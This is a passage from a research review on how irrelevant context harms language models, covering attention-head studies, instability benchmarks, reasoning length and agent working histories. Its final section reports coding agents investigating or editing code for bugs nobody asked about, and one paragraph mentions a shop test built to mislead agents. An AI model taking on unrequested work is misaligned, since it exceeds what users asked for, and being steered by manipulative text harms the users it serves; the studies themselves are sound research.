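The main direct effect of the irrelevant text was to raise the logits of its own words, such as "Computers". It lowered the logit of the correct answer, "Berlin", only indirectly, because the attention heads contributed less from the question itself. This drop was large only in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and was very small in Llama and Mistral.

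Competition for attention may explain part of this. The irrelevant text took between 9% and 25% of these heads' attention. In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, a good part of that came from the words that specify what is being asked for. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of it came from an uninformative marker at the start of the text, and the largest drop was in what the heads took from the last position. This suggests that earlier layers had already changed the state there, so lost attention can't fully explain the effect.

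Intrusion heads also seem to differ from the heads that cause entrainment. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of the top twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the model, compared with three of Niu and colleagues' 36 entrainment heads. The two sets share no heads, but this is weak evidence because two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average.

### Reversing the damage

Kukreja and colleagues tested whether intrusion heads cause wrong answers by blocking about ten of them from attending to the added context while the model generated its answer. They did not block heads that also attend to useful evidence. If a share $a$ of a head's attention went to the blocked text, softmax redistributes that share over the remaining text, so the weight on everything else is multiplied by $1/(1-a)$. If $a$ is 25%, for example, the question's contribution grows by a third.

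The researchers chose the heads once for each model, using simple factual questions, and then tested them on four other tasks. They measured recovery as

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after the change} - \text{accuracy with distractors}}{\text{accuracy without distractors} - \text{accuracy with distractors}}$$

A second intervention replaced the whole internal state at the last position in a late layer with the state from a run without distractors.

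| Task | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked, including some that read evidence | Clean final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking ten heads, about 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. Masking twenty recovered less, probably because some of the extra heads were useful.

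The results behind the average vary widely. On HotpotQA with eight extra passages, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four extra passages, the mask had little effect. Llama stayed at 44%, Mistral rose from 40% to 42%, Pythia from 32% to 36%, and Qwen fell from 50% to 46%. The PubMedQA figure also drops to 45.3% when the paper compares all three interventions under the same conditions, which would lower the overall average to about 52%.

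Masking also requires someone to identify the irrelevant text first, and a person who can do that could usually just delete it. When the context contained both an irrelevant text and the answer, masking the whole context in a set of twenty intrusion heads made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

The 97.6% recovery is even less practical as a remedy, because it requires running the model on the clean input, which already gives the better answer. It is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers replaced the state in Llama when only two of the 32 layers were left and most of the computation for the next token was done. The high recovery shows that most of the damage passes through the state at the last position, but not where the damage began.

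### What carries over to newer models

The detailed analysis used five open models, released between 2019 and 2024 and trained only to continue text. Kukreja and colleagues repeated the clean-state replacement on three larger models, using the first token of each GSM-IC answer. Distractors lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 57.8% to 40.8%, and replacing the final state with the clean one raised it to 65.6%. Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B also finished slightly above their original accuracy. So the damage passes through the final state in larger models too, but the researchers did not report masking any heads in them.

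The ranking of heads was very similar in Llama 3.1 8B and its version trained to follow instructions, and the clean state recovered 95% to 100% of the lost accuracy in the instruction-trained version. But only six of the ten heads chosen for masking were the same. Masking the ten heads in the instruction-trained version raised the correct token's logit by just 0.006 with a short irrelevant text and lowered it by 0.017 with a long one. The study does not report whether masking improves that version's accuracy on the four tasks.

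None of the experiments on copying or intrusion heads used a reasoning model. Such a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which gives it many more chances to copy a distractor or to correct the mistake. Dilution applies to any model that uses softmax attention over its whole context, although the context length at which it becomes a problem varies. Researchers have to identify the heads again for each model, which requires access to its internal calculations. Only the developer has that access for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

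## Whether stronger models and longer reasoning remove the effect

Anyone can test a closed model by asking it the same question many times, with and without irrelevant text, and comparing the answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) did this with eight models. For most of them, average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on some individual questions changed a great deal.

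### Average accuracy and single questions

The irrelevant text was 10,000 tokens of invented words such as "grfogdm" and "dhnypju". The researchers made the words from random letters so that they would be meaningless and overlap little with the questions. They put the text in a separate message before each of 1,690 questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions), GPQA (graduate science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without invented words and 20 times with them, twice for each of ten different texts. Six models ran without reasoning and two at their lowest reasoning setting.

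For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the model's accuracy with the irrelevant text minus its accuracy without it. Instability is the average size of this change over $N$ questions, whether accuracy goes up or down:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the $m$ questions that suffer most. If $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the largest loss, $\Delta_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on, it equals

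$$\text{WTD} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $m$ to a tenth of the questions. Here is an invented example with five questions, where $m$ is 1:

| Question | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with irrelevant text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| B | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| C | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| D | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 58% | 58% | 0 |

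The average has not changed, but the instability is (60 + 40 + 20)/5 = 24 points and the worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

Chance alone would make both measures positive. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of 20 attempts differ by about 13 points on average even when nothing has changed, and selecting the worst tenth of questions favors those where chance lowered the score most. The researchers therefore simulated experiments in which both sets of answers came from the runs without irrelevant text, and subtracted the simulated values from the observed ones. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, the observed loss in the worst tenth was about 29 points and the simulated loss about 17, leaving a corrected loss of 12.2 points.

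The table gives the largest value for each model on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
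| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.5's worst tenth on GPQA is 19 questions. A loss of 12.2 points on those questions would lower its average by 1.2 points, but its average rose by 0.6 points because it did better on other questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average on GPQA rose by 8.5 points, so averages are not always stable either.

The published losses are probably a little too low. In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues used half of the attempts to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that bad luck in the picking could not inflate the result. The loss was 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 on GPQA and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3, and it was higher than under the main method in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.9 to 24.4 points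 for GPT-5.5.

One of the affected questions was 22 / 2 + 9. Without the invented words, GPT-5.4 first answered 19, then calculated 20 in its explanation and switched to the right option. With them, it also answered 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. The invented words helped with another question, which asked for a vowel without a vertical line of symmetry. GPT-5.4 correctly chose E when the invented words came first, but without them it chose Z, which isn't a vowel.

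### Which questions change

Irrelevant context affects different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy on each question was 0.00, where 1 is a perfect match. Sampling noise can't explain this, because when the researchers split one model's attempts in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73.

Accuracy was no more likely to change on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. It tended to change more on questions where the model's answers already varied, but this didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. A developer therefore can't use one model to list the risky questions for another.

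Ten tokens of invented words were enough to cause some instability. GPT-5.4's loss in the worst tenth kept growing as the invented words increased to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. GPT-5.4 was also unstable with random real words, web pages and a history of unrelated questions and answers. The history caused the most instability, probably because it looked most like the task.

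It is unclear how much of this effect is due to distraction. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless changes to a prompt's format shifted accuracy by up to 76%, and ten nonsense words may have a similar effect. Their noise correction compares repeated runs of an identical prompt. To tell whether irrelevant text has an effect beyond that of any change in wording, they would also need to test prompts that were reworded without adding irrelevant text.

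### Instability during training

Zhang and colleagues also tracked instability in Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish copies saved during training. Instability appeared gradually as the model learned to predict text. It rose sharply at the start of a second stage, which used more carefully selected data, then settled at a lower level. It rose again when the developers trained the model on example answers, and again when they trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones.

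Two other models showed the same pattern after their final training. Instability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and from 6.7 to 8.4 in Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's loss in the worst tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points, although its accuracy without irrelevant text improved from 58.5% to 78.5%.

The training data may matter too. Further training an early copy of Olmo on general text and question-answering data raised its instability from 5.0 to 6.5 points. Training the same copy on a mixture of mathematics, code and worked reasoning instead left instability almost unchanged, at 5.2 points. Both mixtures raised accuracy by about 18 to 20 points.

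Part of the rise in instability during training may come from the measure used for these open models, which was based on the probability the model gave to the right option. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options can't change much, and the early copy of Olmo scored 25.4%, about what guessing would give. A more confident model can swing from nearly 100% to nearly 0% on a question. Better training could therefore raise measured instability just by making the model more confident.

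### A little reasoning

The main experiment asked for an answer with a brief explanation, so a model without reasoning often gave its answer before working it out, as GPT-5.4 did with 22 / 2 + 9. With reasoning at its lowest setting, GPT-5.4 wrote only about 130 reasoning tokens per question on MMLU-Pro, but its accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.9%, and both instability and the loss in the worst tenth fell sharply.

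GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, so they asked it to think step by step instead:

| Benchmark | Instability, standard prompt | Instability, step by step | Worst tenth, standard prompt | Worst tenth, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, where answering depends on remembering a fact and reasoning step by step gives the model little to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1 was right less than 5% of the time, so its accuracy could not fall much.

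Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high did not further reduce the loss in the worst tenth for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 had mostly stopped making calculation errors, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or solved a different problem from the one asked.

### Easy questions and long reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits you have, so the correct answer is always 2. Between that information and the question, the researchers put one to five distractors, either puzzle-like statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code.

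The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they gave the model a reasoning budget and told it in capital letters to use all of it. In the natural version, they let the model decide how long to reason, took five attempts at each question and sorted them by reasoning length.

With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With Python code, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect on the probability version. DeepSeek R1 showed no clear trend in the controlled version, but in the natural version with five distractors, its accuracy fell from about 70% on the shortest attempts to 30% on the longest. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, as if they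 had to use everything in the prompt.

The natural version can't show that long reasoning caused the errors, because confusion may make a model both write more and answer incorrectly. Results on a set of logic puzzles suggest that this happens. When the models chose how long to reason, longer attempts were less accurate for all nine models, yet four of them generally did better when the researchers gave them a larger budget. The controlled results for Claude are better evidence because the researchers set the budget. Claude's accuracy on the probability version also fell when the prompt said it did not have to use the whole budget.

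The same confound affects a result in an appendix to NoisyBench. Lee and colleagues sorted five attempts by length and found that longer attempts were less accurate on every benchmark when the context held a hard negative.

The kind of distractor made a large difference in Gema and colleagues' tests. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy on the counting questions by at most two points. Longer reasoning also did not clearly lower accuracy on the hardest variants of GSM-IC. Those word problems needed fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens, and their added sentences were simple facts. The harmful distractors in the counting task were small problems that the model could try to solve.

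A model can also give too much weight to details that only sound important. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73, but Claude Opus 4 relied more on sleep and stress the longer it reasoned. Adding examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

### Hard problems and reasoning cut short

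Irrelevant text can also make a model reason too little. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad mathematics problems and the science questions in GPQA. All five reasoning models they tested wrote less than they did without the plays.

| Model | Olympiad: cut in reasoning | Olympiad: points lost | GPQA: cut in reasoning | GPQA: points lost |
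|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43% | 6.7 | 44% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32% | 5.7 | 44% | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 9.8 | 66% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 2.5 | 16% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 21% | 4.0 | 31% | 3.6 |

The paper's text gives larger accuracy losses of 9% to 15% on the olympiad problems, but those figures match a different condition, in which the model had to solve two problems in one prompt. That condition tests the effect of extra work rather than irrelevant text. Gupta and colleagues found a smaller loss from extra work, with accuracy falling from 88.3% to 82.2% when models had to count keywords while solving a word problem.

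The largest cut in reasoning the paper reports, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered GPQA questions after one unrelated exchange with the user. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so most of the reasoning it skipped had made little difference to its accuracy.

When the models mentioned the Shakespeare plays at all, they usually called them irrelevant, so the plays did not seem to confuse them. The models also did almost as much reasoning as before to reach a first answer. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first answer shrank by 12%, while the reasoning after it, where the model checks its work, shrank by 36%.

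To test whether the irrelevant text itself reduced checking, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text in the context and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, although the reasoning up to that point was identical. Its reported confidence in the same unfinished work was also higher when Shakespeare was in the context.

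Shorter reasoning explains only part of the lost accuracy. After Gemma 4 finished an olympiad problem with Shakespeare's plays in the context, the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again." and let it continue. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% if the plays stayed in the context and to 71.8% if they were removed, close to the 72.7% it scored when the plays were never included. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less. With the plays removed, its accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.3%, compared with 74.5% when they were never included.

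Training gave a similar result. The researchers trained a version of Olmo 3 on examples that often included irrelevant text, and it then reasoned for almost as long with Shakespeare in the prompt as without. The added text still lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training. A model can apparently learn to write as much checking as usual but still check less effectively.

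### Why reasoning can help or hurt

These results are compatible if we ask what extra reasoning can still change. Suppose a model already has the right answer on a share $a$ of the questions. Further reasoning corrects a wrong answer with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,h$$

which is positive only if $c/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. On the fruit questions, $a$ is about 0.99, so extra reasoning helps only if it is 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Distractors that look like problems make $h$ larger, and accuracy falls. On the olympiad problems, $a$ is around two thirds, so being twice as likely is enough. Shakespeare gives the model no rival calculation, but it stops the model from checking answers that often need correction. When Rodionov and colleagues ran a smaller set of these problems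 50 times each, the losses were mostly on the medium and hard ones.

The type of text also affects how long a model reasons. More distractors made Claude reason longer on the fruit questions, and Lee and colleagues saw longer reasoning with text that resembled the question. Text with nothing to solve in it seems to shorten reasoning, even when it is on the right subject. On the olympiad problems, mathematical lemmas with proofs shortened reasoning about as much as Shakespeare did. The shortening does not occur in every model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, invented words shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at its high setting by 20% but lengthened GPT-5.4's by 10%.

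These studies also measure different things. Rodionov and colleagues report changes in average accuracy, so larger changes on individual questions may not show up in their figures. Zhang and colleagues measure those changes directly, but mostly in tests without reasoning. Gema and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected reasoning to do harm, so their results show that reasoning can do harm but don't measure how often it does.

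### Whether the problem is fading

There is a good case that the effect is shrinking as models get stronger. GPT-5.5 is more stable than its predecessors on most benchmarks, even without reasoning. The table shows the loss, in points, in the worst tenth.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 19.7 | 26.2 | 10.0 |
| GPQA | 22.7 | 21.7 | 12.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
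| SimpleQA | 11.8 | 7.4 | 11.0 |

A small amount of reasoning removes much of the effect that remains in stronger models. People mostly use the best models with reasoning on, so results without reasoning exaggerate the problem they face. The worst results in Gema and colleagues' tests come from 2025 models on artificial questions, and o3 already resisted most of those distractors. Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy on GPQA after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Results on school problems and in very long conversations also suggest that irrelevant context harms the best models less.

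Newer models also resist text written to mislead them. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in an online shop designed to steer them away from the best purchase. At low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 90.0% of the time. Such text is closer to an attack than to stray context, but a model that can resist it should also be able to ignore an accidental distractor.

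One reason to think the problem persists is that irrelevant text in practice is often harder to recognize as irrelevant than nonsense or Shakespeare. NoisyBench's hard negatives and Akimitsu's irrelevant passages both caused large losses in accuracy. Progress is also uneven. GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 on two of the four benchmarks in the table, and the final stages of training made several open models less stable. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant text either. When Islam and colleagues added 64 irrelevant rules to a logic problem, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65%, while two larger models without reasoning training made no errors with 128.

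Reasoning is also an unreliable safeguard because irrelevant text can weaken it. A model that checks its work less and is more confident is likely to miss the errors that reasoning should catch. Asking for more effort does not fix this. With a prompt that demanded maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more after a Shakespeare passage, but its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. A stable average also gives little reassurance to someone who depends on one particular answer, because nobody can predict which answers will change.

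Most of the evidence that the effect fades comes from tests with obviously irrelevant text, while the evidence that it persists comes mostly from smaller and older models or from text that resembles the relevant material. With obviously irrelevant text, the effect seems more likely to fade than persist, at least when a leading model has some room to reason. The large losses in NoisyBench are substantial evidence that the effect persists when irrelevant text resembles the relevant material, but few tests have repeated them on the newest models.

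### Models released since September 2026

Most available tests of the newest models don't compare the same question with and without irrelevant text. The closest evidence on stability comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which contains 136 easy problems, many with pictures, in four closely related versions each. It measures how often a model solves all four versions four times in a row.

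| Model | Single attempts correct | All 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across questions, it would get all 16 attempts at a question right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong, and its results on the rest hardly vary. A model this consistent has fewer borderline answers that irrelevant text could change. The Claude models vary more, although refusals account for some of their failures.

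Small changes to a question can still make even these models fail. When one of the twelve best models failed on any of a question's four versions, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three every time. Some versions may be harder than others, since different models often failed on the same one. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model missed the changed detail and solved a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise. In 2025, Gema and colleagues similarly found that models tried to apply the birthday paradox to a question that only asked how many rooms there were.

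More reasoning made many of these models more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 attempts right on 35.3% of questions at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort, but Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed. The gains were mainly on text and symbols. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which longer reasoning did little to fix.

*Argo-Bench* (2026) is closer to ordinary work, because its agents have to work with large amounts of company data. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 32.6 at its lowest effort to 59.5 at its highest, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 33.3 to 51.8. So extra reasoning helps these models on cluttered tasks, although the benchmark doesn't measure how much the clutter lowers their scores. Longer reasoning can be a problem for models with shorter context windows, because it fills them sooner. All 65 runs that filled the context window came from Qwen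 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models.

Repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would directly test whether neutral irrelevant text still lowers accuracy. Their code is public, but the full experiment requires 67,600 answers from each model, and more for each added reasoning setting or type of distractor.

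## Irrelevant text in the working history of agents

Researchers choose and add the irrelevant text in tests on single questions, but an agent collects such text as it works, because most of what it reads is useful for only a few steps.

### One task in ten steps

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that produces wrong invoices because it still applies the old tax rate after a change on 1 July. The agent starts with 14,000 tokens in its context. The task and the project's rules take up 2,000, and descriptions of 40 tools take up the other 12,000, although the agent will use only four of them.

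The token counts in the table are invented. In the last column, a whole result counts as needed if the agent will still use any line of it.

| Step | What the agent does | Tokens added | Last needed | Still needed after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the project's files | 1,500 | Step 4 | 4,700 of 15,500 |
| 2 | Searches the code for "tax" and gets 60 matches | 4,000 | Step 3 | 8,700 of 19,500 |
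| 3 | Opens a tax module that the program no longer uses | 6,000 | Never | 4,700 of 25,500 |
| 4 | Opens the settings file, which names the right module and sets the date format | 1,000 | Step 9 | 4,200 of 26,500 |
| 5 | Opens the right module | 5,000 | Step 9 | 9,200 of 31,500 |
| 6 | Runs the test command given in the project's rules, which finds no tests | 500 | Step 8 | 9,700 of 32,000 |
| 7 | Edits the module so that the rate depends on the invoice date | 1,000 | Final report | 10,700 of 33,000 |
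| 8 | Finds the tests in another folder and runs them, and two fail | 8,000 | Step 10 | 18,200 of 41,000 |
| 9 | Corrects the edit | 500 | Final report | 12,700 of 41,500 |
| 10 | Runs the tests again, and all pass | 500 | Final report | 5,200 of 42,000 |

At the end, the agent needs about an eighth of its context. Some parts of the rest are probably more harmful than others. The list of files has little in common with the code the agent is writing. The unused tax module closely resembles the right one, so it is a hard negative. The copy of the right module from step 5 is out of date once the agent edits the file in step 7, and the context then contains two conflicting versions.

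A mistaken plan can also stay in the context. In *Pokémon Red*, the player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade, which the 2004 remake changed to tea. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, says that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for the tea or trying to give it to the guard. Breunig calls this context poisoning, in which an error enters the context and the model can't get past it.

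### A model's own earlier answers

The best-known experiment on this kind of leftover text is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one more fact per message. Models often tried to answer before they had all the facts, and their failed attempts stayed in the context.

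The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and ran each conversation ten times. Splitting the instruction lowered scores by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's average over the six tasks fell from 76 to 49 out of 100. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

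Most of the loss occurred because the models became much less consistent, although they could still do the tasks. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores over the ten runs. In split conversations, the 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the two scores more than doubled, to about 50 points.

In a follow-up on four of the tasks, the user repeated everything in one message at the end of the split conversation. This helps separate the effect of the old answers from the effect of receiving the facts one at a time.

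| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, then all in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation had become irrelevant. That conversation still lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 18 points and GPT-4o's by 14, about half of what each lost in the split version.

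Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss fell from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated its test. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on five models and found losses from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 points for the small open model Qwen3-14B.

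Li and colleagues then took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. On a smaller set of 264 conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and by 6.8 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. Nearly all of the gain on this set therefore came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening them.

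The 2.7-point gain is only about a seventh of the average loss in these conversations. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the facts being scattered over several messages, which the replacement did not change. The effect also varied widely by task and model. Removing old replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to other software, but lowered them by 13.3 points on programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its old replies.

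On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement corrected 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these outcomes would have changed on any rerun. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their single-reply replacements twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

A model's old replies also cause errors in real conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had another model examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in conversations taken from public chat logs. It flagged 104 of them (14.3%) for carrying over something wrong from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code that used one plotting method and later asked for a different one. The model kept a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug.

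Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 cases they retested disappeared. They conclude that the content of the replies caused the problem, rather than the length. But this result was almost inevitable, because removing the old replies left the model with nothing to carry over. Li and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because it measures whether the final answer is right.

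Training can recover much of the performance that models lose when an instruction is split across several messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a split instruction as they would have responded to the complete one. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### Descriptions of unused tools

Before an agent can use a tool, it needs a description of what the tool does and what input it takes. According to *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), which cites Anthropic, these descriptions can take up more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads the user's first request.

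Early tests found large drops in accuracy. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) placed the right tool among randomly chosen ones and increased the list from about 8,000 to 120,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by 7% to 85%, depending on the model and the dataset, excluding one outlier. With longer lists, the models more often wrote requests in the wrong format or made things up.

Recent models handle unrelated tools much better. In *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added up to 1,500 unrelated tools to the lists given to agents running on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and report only a "subtle degradation" in how often the agents completed their tasks. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent running on a Qwen model completed nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools, but used almost twice as many tokens per task with 200. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fitted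 in the context window and the agent could not run.

These results probably understate the problem, because unrelated tools are the easiest to ignore. Zheng and colleagues excluded tools that overlapped with the tasks because their added tools only returned errors, and an agent that sensibly chose an overlapping tool could have failed for an artificial reason. *SPRING-5* (2026) also used tools with very different purposes, and found that adding up to nine of them did not make an agent's work more expensive.

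Similar tools seem harder for models to handle. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Its example is two thermodynamic calculators that make slightly different assumptions about their input. However, a search program chose which tools the model saw, so some of the loss came from the search missing the right one.

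A tool can also be the wrong choice only because the agent uses it at the wrong time. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) counts tools that will be useful later among those that can mislead an agent now. In the invoice task, a tool that publishes the repaired program would be relevant after step 10, but using it right after step 7 would be a serious mistake.

### Outdated instructions and old comments

In step 6 of the invoice task, the agent ran a test command that no longer worked. This happened in a real project, pyflow, whose developers moved some tests to a new folder in July 2026 but left the old folder in the instructions for coding agents. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied this and two other outdated instructions in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. They planted 22 bugs and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them with the instruction left outdated, corrected or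 removed, in 732 runs total.

| Outdated instruction | Runs that followed it | Bugs fixed (outdated / corrected) | Typical tool calls (outdated / corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 79 / 79 | 10.2 / 9.6 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 / 77 | 9.6 / 9.6 |
| Location of a piece of code | 0 of 84 | 84 / 84 | 6.1 / 6.3 |

The line that gave an outdated location for some code was irrelevant because no task required that code, and the agents ignored the line every time. The test command was relevant but wrong, so most of the problems here came from false information rather than distraction.

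The agents still fixed nearly every bug, but the outdated command meant that some of their checks ran no tests. They usually passed the test output through a small program that shows only the last few lines. That program finished normally, so the system reported success even when no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the repair ran no tests. Sonnet went on to run real tests in all 40 runs, and typically needed 7.8 tool calls instead of 5.8. The difference in tool calls was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

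Sonnet also needed 7.8 calls when the researchers deleted the command, because it had to work out how to run the tests itself. Deleting a wrong instruction can therefore leave an agent needing as many calls as before.

Google engineers have studied a similar problem on a far larger scale. Programmers often leave "TODO" comments in code as reminders of unfinished work, and many of these comments remain long after the work is done. Saccone and Garikapati (2026), in *Agent Distraction*, analyzed millions of sessions in which Google's coding agents read files. In 13% of the sessions, the agent read a comment that cited a numbered bug report. It ignored the comment in 94% of encounters and investigated the bug or tried to fix it in the other 6%. In 83% of the sessions where it acted, the developer had not asked it to.

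About 41% of these unrequested detours concerned bugs that were already closed, including one fixed in 2023. Another 57% concerned open bugs, and the agent edited code in 39% of those. The comments about open bugs were up to date, so the agent's mistake was to take on work outside its task.

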